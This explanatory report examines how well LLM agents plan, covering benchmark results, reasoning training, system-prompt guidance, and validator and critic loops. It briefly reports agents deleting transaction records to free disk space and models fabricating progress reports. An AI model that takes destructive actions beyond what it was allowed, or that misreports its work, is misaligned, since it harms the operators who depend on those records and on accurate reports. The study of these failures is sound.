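Puzzles with formal rules leave out much of what agents do. *Agent Planning Benchmark* is closer to agents' actual work. Its 4,209 cases cover 22 fields and are based partly on existing agent tests and partly on real traffic from a public agent platform. In 1,109 of them, the model receives a system prompt, a request and a set of tools, and must write its whole plan before anything runs, listing each tool call with its arguments and a reason for making it. These cases therefore test planning failures in almost exactly the strict sense.

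The table gives results for nine of the 12 models, in percent. The error rates can overlap.

| Model | Whole plan correct | Goal misunderstood | Constraint violated | Faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 0.3 | 16.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 1.1 | 16.7 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 1.0 | 24.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 1.5 | 28.0 | 17.5 |
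| Qwen3VL-32B | 22.5 | 1.5 | 48.2 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 1.7 | 43.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 10.7 | 3.1 | 50.0 | 38.1 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4 | 7.8 | 49.7 | 45.1 |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 on these tasks, with nothing else changed, raises the share of correct plans from about one in five to three in four. Faulty logic falls by more than 80%, but constraint violations fall by only about 60% and are GPT-5's most common error. Models are apparently improving faster at putting steps in order than at following every rule. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may well do better on both.

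Size alone does not explain the differences. Qwen3VL-32B slightly outscored a related model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), although the larger model uses only some of its parameters at a time.

The rates for misunderstood goals are low, at 0.3% to 7.8%, because the category is defined narrowly. The agent that deleted transaction records to free disk space had adopted the wrong goal, but an assessor could classify its error as a violated constraint instead. The category also excludes requests with essential information missing. The low rates therefore mean that models rarely misread complete, clear requests.

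The gap between models narrows when they can see results. In another 900 cases, the model received the record of a partly finished task and chose the next one to three actions. GPT-5 was right 77.4% of the time and GPT-4o 57.6%, a difference of 20 points instead of 55. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different tasks, but it suggests that the choice of model matters most when an agent must plan the whole task in advance.

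The tests with irrelevant tools give less support to the view that the model decides. GPT-5's score for whole plans fell to 55% (see the previous section), so its failure rate almost doubled with no change to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 79.3% to 67.0% and Gemini 3 Pro from 77.2% to 69.9%. GPT-5 did worse than both once the irrelevant tools were added, so the best model without such tools may not be the best with them. But even with them, GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4o did without them (26.7%).

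These figures are less reliable than those from the puzzles because a language model judged the plans against reference solutions, and it can misjudge a plan in ways that a validator cannot. Judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but they might explain a difference of three points.

### How training for reasoning could help

Reasoning models write out their intermediate work before they act, which gives them a chance to catch a bad plan. In the three-block task, where the goal is to put B on C, such a model might first consider moving A onto C. It then writes that A would cover C and block B, so it drops the idea and decides to put A on the table instead. The agent's first tool call therefore follows the corrected plan.

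Here the model tracks the state, checks each step against the rules, and backtracks from dead ends. Developers can encourage such habits through reinforcement learning. In one common form, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores the results, and training makes the text of the more successful attempts more likely. The program doesn't need to recognise good reasoning. If checking a step tends to produce valid plans, the model learns to check more often. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had trained o1 in roughly this way, but the company had published few details.

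Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found signs of state tracking in Gemini 3 Pro. They gave it Blocksworld problems in which the facts about each tower appeared in scrambled order. When it succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) for each step of the shortest plan, whether the plan was short or long. Working through the problem a step at a time would explain this steady rate better than recalling answers would. In one case, the summary of its reasoning shows it listing, in order, the seven blocks above the one it needed and later checking the names against the starting position.

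The evidence for backtracking is thinner. Corrêa and colleagues noticed that in Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers. This procedure is sensible, but it never reaches a dead end, so the model never needs to backtrack.

Better reasoning may also improve some planning skills more than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions of eight kinds about planning problems. They then compared statistical explanations of which model got which question right. The one they preferred has two separate abilities:

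P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The formula multiplies the two probabilities, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on the first and 20% on the second answers correctly 19% of the time.

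The first ability, working out which actions are possible and what they change, improved as models grew and as they reasoned for longer. The second, working out whether a goal can be reached at all and which facts must become true along the way, hardly improved. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files for recording explored positions and dead ends, but for seven of the eight models that could use them, this did not raise overall accuracy above ordinary reasoning. Huang and colleagues did not test the much larger models that lead the other comparisons, so those models may not share this weakness.

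### Training that does not transfer

A high score can also come from training on very similar problems. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on 40,000 examples from ten planning domains. The model then wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains, but solved none of 500 problems in two domains outside its training.

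The model's plans for the unfamiliar domains were mostly well formed and seldom broke a precondition, so checking them one step at a time would have found little wrong. But the plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned which actions were allowed but not how to choose among them for a new purpose.

The model was also sensitive to trivial changes in format. When the researchers trained another copy on the same plans with the time stamps and brackets removed, its success in Blocksworld was 4% instead of 90%. They then tried reinforcement learning, using the validator VAL to score plans. A plan scored 1 if it was valid, 0.1 if it was well formed but missed the goal, and −0.1 if it violated a precondition. Success in Blocksworld recovered to 92%, but the model still solved no problems in the two new domains. Rewarding valid plans is evidently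 not enough to produce a general planner when the model is this small and was trained on only ten domains.

This probably applies much less to the largest models, since they do well in many domains and still do well when the names change. But the competition domains have been public for years, and nobody outside the companies knows how much similar material the models trained on. The warning applies more directly to a company that trains a small model on its own past tasks, because the model may look excellent until the tasks change.

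### Valid plans that are longer than necessary

The success rates so far count a roundabout plan the same as a direct one. Bohnet and colleagues calculated the shortest possible plan for each of their problems and compared Gemini 3 Pro's plans with it. When the model had to dig out a single block from tall towers, it solved only 13 of 48 problems, but every valid plan was as short as possible, including one with 619 steps. On the hardest problems, it sometimes wrote only a few dozen steps when more than a thousand were needed.

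The model did worse when the subtasks depended on one another. In one set of problems, each tower held two blocks that the goal required, and the model had to alternate between towers instead of finishing one at a time. It produced valid plans for 18 of 50 problems. Only five of those plans were as short as possible, and the others were typically 25% to 35% too long. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model has an efficient method for independent subtasks but uses a less efficient one when they interact.

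A longer plan is not a planning failure if it works and breaks no rule, but it costs more to run, and each additional step could go wrong. Real tasks often have interdependent parts, so results from problems with independent parts probably overstate how well models plan.

### Choosing experiments

Another test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), separates the quality of an agent's decisions from its skill in carrying them out. It gives models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the experiment code. Differences in performance between models should therefore come from their choices.

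They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one AI chip. The best human attempt at each problem set the standard. The model's score is the computing time the expert needed divided by the time the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the model scores 2.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. The second figure is uncertain because there were only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The trend is clearer, with scores doubling about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since. The quality of the final results has grown more steadily, doubling about every 15 months, so the recent acceleration comes from models reaching good results faster.

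Claude Opus 5.0 also scored higher here when it reasoned for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. That version often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Both are signs of careful planning, but the improvement over the ordinary version was too small to be certain.

*TasteVal* does not measure planning failures in the strict sense, because the model sees the result of each experiment before it chooses the next. It also shows that even a strong model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck, whereas the best human experts did. None of the 540 final submissions from 18 models contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the humans' submissions.

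Models seem to be worse at judging which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared the models' preferences with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert and about 50% for guessing. The two tests cover different work, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the pattern that models do best when someone else has set the goal.

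Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this directly. For four of their problems, they rewrote the instructions to leave out how they would score the work, and removed the data the model had used to check its progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models tried to build their own tests instead. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. With only four problems, the drops could be due to chance. If they are real, leaving out the measure of success cut each model's efficiency by about half, equivalent to losing more than three months of progress at the recent rate.

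## The view that the instructions decide

Most of the tests in the previous section gave the model a complete problem. A Blocksworld puzzle, for example, supplies the starting state, the rules and the goal, so the score measures only how well the model finds a plan. An agent doing real work has to infer much of this from its prompt. If it gets the goal or a rule wrong, better planning won't correct the mistake.

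Experiments also support this view. In several tests, the same model's success rate rose or fell by a wide margin when its instructions changed.

### What a system prompt can supply

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the organisation works. It suggests testing a prompt by showing it to a colleague who knows little about the task, and says that if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too.

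The server from the first section shows what such an employee would be missing. Suppose an operator wants 100 GB of free space and the system prompt contains only "You maintain our servers. Be careful and efficient." A reasonable plan would be to list the largest files, delete old ones that nobody has opened for years until 100 GB are free, and report back. This would be fine on many servers, but here it destroys six-year-old transaction records. This prompt lacks the rule that the agent ignored in the earlier example.

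A very capable model might look inside the files, recognise financial records and ask before deleting them. But it could not work out that this company keeps records for seven years, or that the backup may go to a second machine. Somebody has to provide that information in the prompt or in a file the agent will read.

| What the developer states | Example | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A database upgrade tonight needs the space | The agent keeps the backup, since the upgrade could fail |
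| Local facts | There is a 120 GB backup, and a second machine can store it | Moving a file becomes an alternative to deleting one |
| Constraints | Transaction records stay on this server for seven years | The records are off limits, however old they look |
| Permitted side effects | The agent may move the backup but may not remove anything else | The agent leaves other people's files alone |
| Success | 100 GB free, a checked copy of the backup, and all records in place | The agent checks the copy before deleting the original |
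| When to stop or ask | The copy fails its check, or the second machine is full | The agent reports the problem and deletes nothing |

With this prompt, the natural plan is to check the space on the second machine, copy the backup, verify the copy, delete the original, and confirm that 100 GB are free and the records are still there. The same model now has a different planning problem. The purpose and the definition of success narrow the goal, the local facts fill in the starting state, and the constraints and permitted side effects rule out some actions. The last row covers the case where no valid plan exists.

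Anthropic also recommends explaining the reason for a rule. Its example is an instruction never to use ellipses, which works better if the prompt adds that the answer will go to a text-to-speech engine that can't pronounce them. Claude can then apply the reason to cases the rule doesn't mention. On the server, a developer might add that auditors can ask to see any transaction from the past seven years. An agent told this has a reason to keep the index that makes the records searchable, even though the index isn't a transaction record.

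A single fact about its environment can change how an agent plans. The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, tested GPT-5 before its release and found that the model sometimes stopped to ask the user what to do next. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5, Cursor's developers added an explanation that the editor shows every change as a proposal the user can reject. The model then carried out longer tasks with fewer interruptions. Asking first is sensible when an edit might be permanent, and before the change GPT-5 had no information showing that users could reject its edits. OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement.

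In the same guide, OpenAI recommends different uncertainty thresholds for different tools, so that an agent stops to ask the user much more readily before deleting a file than before searching for one. OpenAI also suggests having the agent restate the user's goal and outline its plan before it calls any tool. This is meant to help users follow the work, but it also gives them a chance to catch a wrong goal before the agent acts on it.

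### Early gains from prompting

OpenAI published some of the first figures in its 2025 guide to GPT-4.1, a model that did not reason privately before answering. OpenAI recommended that every agent's system prompt remind the agent to keep going until it has solved the problem, to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result. Together, these three reminders raised OpenAI's internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, by close to 20%. Prompting for explicit plans raised the pass rate by 4%.

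OpenAI does not specify whether these are percentage points or percentages of the earlier score. If the two figures are comparable, most of the gain came from persistence and from looking things up. Those habits can affect the first plan too, because an agent that has to look things up will plan to read before it edits. In OpenAI's sample run, GPT-4.1 received a bug report containing only the misspelled word "Typerror". It replied that this was too vague to start debugging, listed what it needed to find out, and planned to search for test files and logs. Its first tool call listed the contents of the project folder. This is a good start, but OpenAI does not show how the model handled the same report without the reminders.

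Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) reports a more informative test. The tool only adds a thought to a log, which gives Claude a place to write while it works. Anthropic tried it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent must follow a company's policies. On the airline tasks, where the policy is complicated, Anthropic compared four setups of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

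One setup combined the tool with a prompt that explained how to use it. Before acting, Claude was to list the applicable rules, check that it had all the necessary information, and make sure the planned action complied with the policy. The prompt also contained worked examples, including one about cancelling a flight, in which the notes cover the details to collect, the 24-hour cancellation window, the ticket class and the insurance, and end with a short plan. Another setup used extended thinking, in which Claude reasons before it begins its response.

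| Arrangement | Success on a single attempt | Success on all five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Think tool with the prompt | 58.4% | 34.0% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| Think tool alone | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Neither | 33.2% | 10.0% |

These figures come from the article's table and amount to a relative gain of 76%. In the article's text, Anthropic gives 57.0% for the tool with the prompt and 37.0% for the baseline, a smaller but still large relative gain of 54%.

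The prompt appears to have mattered more than the tool. The tool alone added about seven points, and the prompt added another 18. The prompt made an even greater difference to reliability. The tool alone made Claude no more likely to succeed on all five attempts at a task, but adding the prompt raised the number of airline tasks on which it did so from five to 17 out of 50 (34%).

The experiment didn't test the prompt without the tool, so the prompt may have helped only because Claude had somewhere to write. Some of the gain may also have come from the airline rules in the worked examples rather than the reasoning method they illustrated. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. These faults make the exact figures less reliable, but they probably don't account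 for so large a difference, because all four arrangements faced the same tasks.

Anthropic saw much smaller gains where the instructions were simpler. On τ-bench's retail tasks, which have an easier policy, the tool alone raised success from 78.3% to 81.2%, while extended thinking scored 77.0%. On SWE-bench, a similar tool added an average of 1.6%. Guidance on how to reason through a policy seems to help most when the policy is complicated.

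None of these figures measures the first plan on its own. OpenAI's planning reminder applied before every tool call, and Anthropic's prompt applied both before actions and after tool results. The agents may have started with better plans, become better at correcting bad ones, or both.

In December 2025, Anthropic added a note recommending extended thinking instead of the tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved enough to offer similar benefits. Part of the benefit that had come from the prompt and the tool now came from a change to the model.

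### What happens when the guidance is removed

Newer experiments instead start with good instructions and take parts away. *HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on 2,133 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent had up to 50 steps per task, and the researchers averaged the results of three runs.

The agent succeeded on 65.7% of the tasks with its full instructions, which included general guidance and a paragraph about the particular families of task it would face. Without that paragraph, success fell 16.5 points to 49.2%. With only that paragraph, success fell 3.7 points to 62.0%. The specific guidance evidently helped far more than the general guidance. The agent also used about a quarter more tokens per task without the paragraph, which would be consistent with spending more time working out what to do.

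A model of this size probably needs more help than a leading one, but large models can also depend on guidance when the software is unfamiliar. In *MatToolBench*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 204 materials science tasks. When they removed hints about how to work in JADE, a program for analysing X-ray data, the success rate of ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8 fell from 25% to 5%. GPT-5.4's fell from 15% to 0% on a materials database. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on tasks in the plotting program OriginPro fell from 17 out of 32 points to 5.2 without any workflow support.

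These samples are small. JADE has 20 tasks, so Doubao went from five successes to one. Wu and colleagues also chose to highlight these three results, so the typical drop may be smaller. The pattern is still plausible, because the web has little about such programs and scientists often learn the conventions from one another. A model trained on millions of pages about spreadsheets can guess how a new one works, but its training data contains much less about a microscope's control software.

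Hints should therefore help most where a tool's conventions are unusual. The models' overall scores are consistent with this, although they don't measure the effect of hints. The best model solved 85% of the tasks on OPTIMADE, a database interface with well-documented queries, while no model solved more than 20% in DigitalMicrograph, a microscopy program with a crowded screen.

In the same results, the best model completed only 25% of the tasks in graphical programs, even with the guidance. Many of those failures were probably not planning failures, since an agent can choose the right menu and still click in the wrong place.

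Developers can automate some of the work of writing this guidance. Jiang and colleagues used a process that revised the instructions after each round of training tasks, chose the version that performed best on a separate set of tasks, and kept it unchanged for the final test. In one comparison on ALFWorld, the resulting instructions led to 66.2% success, against 63.3% for instructions from SkillOpt, another automatic method, and used less than a third as many tokens.

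The gains are not dependable, though. On GAIA2, a test with 480 scenarios, SkillOpt raised the success rate of a larger Qwen model from 42.7% to 46.9%, but with a third method, AutoSaddler, the rate was 42.1%. Each agent attempted each scenario only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance. An automatic process also learns only from the tasks and scores it receives, so if no training task on the server involved old transaction records, nothing would prompt it to add a rule about them.

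### From steps to outcomes

OpenAI's 2025 sample prompt for GPT-4.1 contained an eight-part procedure. The agent had to understand the problem, investigate the code, develop a plan, make small changes, debug, test, verify and reflect. Most parts had several detailed instructions.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* gives nearly the opposite advice. Developers should describe the outcome, the success criteria, the allowed side effects and when to stop, then let the model choose how to get there. OpenAI says that earlier models needed more help to stay on track, but that with GPT-5.5, detailed directions can add noise, narrow the range of solutions the model considers, and make its answers mechanical. OpenAI recommends them only when the exact path matters.

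On the server, an old prompt might contain the steps "list the largest files, sort them by age, and delete the oldest until there is enough space". Someone may have written this for a weaker model on a server that held only temporary files. A newer model that follows the steps faithfully will never consider moving the backup. The developer has in effect written the plan without seeing the situation the agent would face, so the error in the plan belongs to the developer more than to the model.

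Some parts of a procedure still need to be explicit. The agent must check the copy before it deletes the original, whichever route it takes. OpenAI suggests keeping words like "always" and "never" for such requirements and using decision rules for judgements, such as when to search again.

Anthropic has reached similar conclusions. It says that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than handwritten steps, although it still recommends numbered steps when order or completeness matters. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make results worse.

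In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One deleted rule was to write no comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line. Anthropic had needed the rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments, even though it was wrong for some users and some kinds of code. In the new prompt, the instruction is just to write code that reads like the code around it.

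This is the best evidence against the view that the instructions decide. If most of a system prompt can be removed without measurable harm, the removed part was deciding little. But Anthropic kept some of the text by moving its directions for code review and verification into skills, which Claude can load when it needs them. Coding evaluations also tend to reward code that works, and they might not detect that an agent removed a file somebody wanted.

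Anthropic mostly cut advice about how to do the job, which a better model can increasingly work out for itself. It still encourages developers to record the peculiarities of their projects, such as an unusual location for certain definitions, and to leave out whatever Claude could learn from the files. This fits the ALFWorld results, where removing the specific paragraph hurt the agent's performance far more than removing the general guidance.

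Better models may make missing information more important. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, describes Fable as the first model where the quality of the work depends mainly on how well he can clarify what he has left open. If he is too vague, Claude fills the gaps with standard industry practice, which may not suit the task. If he is too specific, Claude follows his instructions even when changing course would be better. He therefore has Claude interview him about anything ambiguous before it starts. This is one user's experience, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect if models improve at planning faster than people improve at explaining what they want.

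The value of an instruction also depends on which model receives it. Cursor's prompt for earlier models urged them to be "THOROUGH" and to get the "FULL picture" before replying. GPT-5 already gathered information readily, and on small tasks this wording often led it to search repeatedly for information it already had. After Cursor softened the language, the model made better decisions about when to search. OpenAI accordingly recommends starting over with the shortest prompt that works when moving to GPT-5.5. Some upgrades require less rewriting. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says it expects prompts for Fable 5 to perform well on the newer model without changes.

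### Instructions that conflict

A prompt can also contain rules that no plan could satisfy together. In its guide to GPT-5, OpenAI describes an assistant that schedules clinic appointments. One rule forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent. A later rule requires the assistant, in some urgent cases, to assign the earliest slot that day without contacting the patient. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and a developer who added them months apart might never notice the conflict.

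The same prompt requires the assistant to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but also to tell patients with urgent symptoms to call 911 immediately. OpenAI fixes this by adding an explicit exception that has the assistant skip the lookup in an emergency. The conflict affected the assistant's first action, and a more capable model could not have resolved it with certainty, because only the clinic can decide which rule should take priority.

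When instructions conflicted, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tended to follow the one closer to the end of the prompt. GPT-5 spent effort trying to reconcile them, and OpenAI warned that contradictions could therefore harm its performance more than that of other models. For GPT-5.5, the company cautions that a higher reasoning setting can lead to overthinking and unnecessary searches if the instructions conflict. The remedy in that case is to edit the prompt rather than raise the reasoning setting.

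According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra may pause early in its work when a skill file contains unclear or conflicting guidance. On the server, pausing would be much better than following the wrong rule and deleting the records. In routine work it can be a nuisance, particularly if the user doesn't know the file exists. OpenAI strongly recommends checking every file the model can read for instructions that might affect its behaviour, and stating whether the user's request or the skill takes priority.

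GPT-6 Astra is also more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result. Developers who want more independence can use OpenAI's sample instructions, which tell the model to infer the user's intent and to finish everything it already has permission to do before asking for approval. With these instructions, the agent on the server would copy and check the backup before it asked anything. A few sentences in the prompt may therefore determine whether the same model stops at the start of a task or near the end.

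### Rules without enforcement

A developer who forgets a specific rule can still reduce the damage with a general one. Anthropic warns that, without guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 might delete files or take other actions that are hard to reverse. Its sample prompt encourages the model to take local, reversible actions but to ask before destructive ones. Under this prompt, an agent that planned to delete the transaction records would have to show the operator its plan first. The operator might know about the seven-year rule, but might also approve the deletion without reading the list of files.

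Short instructions like this can work very well. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, asking the model to check each claim in its progress reports against a tool result nearly eliminated fabricated reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. That instruction addressed honesty during a run rather than the first plan, but the result shows that a strong model's behaviour can still depend heavily on a couple of sentences.

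Other instructions have little effect. When Anthropic told Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating, the model kept deliberating at medium effort and above, and developers had to change a setting instead. A model can also break a rule it was given, as GPT-5 sometimes did in *Agent Planning Benchmark*.

Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its advice on agents that handle money. It provides system prompt text that forbids Claude from sending any payment itself, even if a person says they have approved it. But the company warns that the text guides Claude and "doesn't enforce anything", so it also recommends that a person approve every call to a tool that can move money.

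## The view that planning stages and outside checks decide

People who hold the third view think the harness should require a written plan from the agent, test that plan, and send it back if it fails. They want the same kind of protection for plans that a program provides when it blocks payments, which works even if the model disobeys a prompt forbidding them.

The best argument for this view distinguishes how often the model writes a bad plan, which depends on the model and its prompt, from how often a bad plan reaches a tool call. A check that catches every bad plan brings the second rate to zero, even with a poor model. With a weak model, the agent may then take longer or be unable to do some tasks, but on a server that is much better than deleting an archive. Strong models need this check too, since even the best one in Corrêa and colleagues' tests left about a third of the tasks unsolved.

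### Propose, check, revise

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) set out a full design of this kind in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They regard an LLM as a good source of ideas for plans but a poor judge of whether the plans work, so they give the judging to separate components called critics. Their loop, LLM-Modulo, runs as follows:

1. The user describes the problem, and the LLM helps fill in missing details.
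2. The LLM proposes a plan.
3. Translators, which can also be LLMs, convert the plan into the format each critic needs.
4. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether every precondition holds, the timing works and the resources suffice. Soft critics judge style and preferences.
5. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt.
6. The LLM proposes another plan, and the loop repeats until every hard critic accepts one or the rounds run out.

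Suppose the LLM proposes the plan ⟨copy, delete, check⟩ to free space on the server. A simple critic might reply only "No, try again". A better one could point out that the deletion comes before the check, list every fault in the plan, or suggest a corrected sequence.

An LLM can serve as a soft critic but not as a hard one, because its approval doesn't guarantee that a plan is correct. Any plan the loop returns has passed the hard critics, so it is correct by their rules. The loop may still fail to find a plan when one exists, since the LLM has to propose it first.

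Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated rounds of prompting. Experts help write the rules once for each domain, and users clarify each problem once. Having them prompt the model repeatedly would take too much of their time. It would also risk a "Clever Hans" effect, in which a person who knows the answer steers the model towards it without noticing. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

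They accept that conventional planners are more efficient on the problems those planners can handle, but argue that separate critics suit a wider range of problems and are easier to combine. They compare the arrangement to NASA mission planning, in which various people and programs each review a plan and can at best report no objection.

The claim in the paper's title, that LLMs can't plan, looks much weaker after the competition results, but the design doesn't depend on it. A better model's plans should pass the critics sooner.

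### What a validator needs

To check a plan for the server, a validator needs the starting state, including the files, their sizes and the free space on the second machine. It also needs each action's preconditions and effects, the goal, and the plan itself in a form it can parse. Somebody has to supply all of this. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that an LLM draft the rules for the actions and an expert correct them. A simulator could replace those rules, but somebody would have to write it too.

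The validator's approval is only as reliable as this information. The validator can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down, and if the figure for free space on the second machine is a week old, it can approve a plan that fails at the first step.

The goal is also an input, and the validator has nothing to check it against. As the server example showed, a plan that deletes the records passes if the agent wrote the goal and left out the rule about keeping them. A validator could also confirm that a query returns everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, even though the company defines churned users differently.

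It therefore matters who writes the goal and the rules. The company could put the seven-year rule into a hard critic that is separate from anything the agent produces, and that critic would reject the deletion even if the agent had ignored the rule. Outside checks like this can catch a wrong goal when it breaks a rule that somebody wrote down in advance, but they can't catch a wrong definition of "churned users" if nobody recorded the right one.

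### Validators in use

In trials by Kambhampati and colleagues, feedback from the validator VAL raised an LLM's success rate to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds, and to 70% in Logistics, but the rate reached only about 10% in Blocksworld with disguised names. They also tested travel planning, where the best existing method with GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded 0.7% of the time. Adding critics for budgets and other constraints made the results about six times as good as the baselines, but the success rate was still low.

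*Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar loop on *PlanBench* with up to five rounds of revision. A program checked each plan's syntax, VAL checked whether the actions could run, and the model received an explanation of any errors.

| Model | Blocksworld, alone | Blocksworld, with feedback | Disguised names, alone | Disguised names, with feedback |
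|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100.0% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

Some gain would come from extra attempts alone. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability q = 0.355, GPT-4o would solve about 93% of the Blocksworld problems within six attempts. It solved only 69.5%, even with explanations of its errors. Some problems must be much harder for it than others, or it must keep repeating its mistakes. When q is close to zero, as with the disguised names, more attempts barely help.

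The model still matters a great deal. With the same feedback on the disguised problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 65.5% and GPT-4o solved 3.8%. The validator kept plans with detectable faults from counting as successes, but it couldn't supply the plans that GPT-4o failed to generate.

The sizes of the gains are uncertain. Claude 3.5's success rate with feedback is 94.7% in another table in the same paper, instead of 83.5%. The paper also doesn't test a version in which the model tried again without explanations, so the effect of the feedback is hard to separate from that of the extra attempts.

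One component of the system seems to address wrong goals. It infers which of several candidate goals the plan most likely serves and warns the model if this differs from the true goal, which comes from the problem file. But for an ordinary request, nobody has written the true goal in that form, and if somebody had, the agent could have used it from the start.

### When the critic is another model

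Most agent tasks have no formal rules for a validator to apply, so developers often use an LLM as the critic instead. *Agent Planning Benchmark* tests this approach with agents that carry out their plans. Three models attempted 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, which tests tool use in simulated conversations, and 200 from τ²-bench, which is related to the customer-service test in the previous section.

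Each model worked in three ways: acting directly, writing a whole plan before acting, and writing the same plan but revising it after one round of criticism. The ToolSandbox scores are percentages that measure how closely a run matches the expected one. The τ²-bench scores are average rewards per task.

| Test and model | Acting directly | Planning first | Planning with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
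| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Writing a plan first helped all three models on τ²-bench, but results on ToolSandbox were mixed, and Qwen did slightly worse. Criticizing and revising the draft then raised all six scores. Since the model and the first draft stayed the same, the improvement must come from the criticism and revision.

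However, the critic was Gemini 3 Pro, a much better planner than GPT-4o on the benchmark's main tasks. It also had access to the answers. On ToolSandbox, it was given the milestones that a successful run should reach and the required states of the environment. On τ²-bench, it was given a correct sequence of actions and the criteria for success.

It had instructions not to reveal any of this, and it returned only a grade, the types of error it had found, and an explanation of their causes. But an explanation can convey part of an answer without quoting it. If the correct sequence includes a refund and the plan doesn't, a remark that the plan leaves part of the request unfinished helps the model find the missing step.

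A critic in a working product would have no reference answers to consult. In the benchmark's own checks, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human annotators on 92.2% of 720 samples when it judged plans with reference answers, and on 80.8% without them. The experiment is good evidence that accurate criticism improves plans, but much weaker evidence that adding a critic will produce accurate criticism.

The plans also improved far more than the results did. On τ²-bench, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that Gemini 3 Pro judged correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, while the average reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Agents can presumably recover from many flaws in a plan, and a good plan doesn't prevent errors in carrying it out. The critic also graded the revised plans, so part of the increase in plans judged correct may just reflect models fixing what it had objected to.

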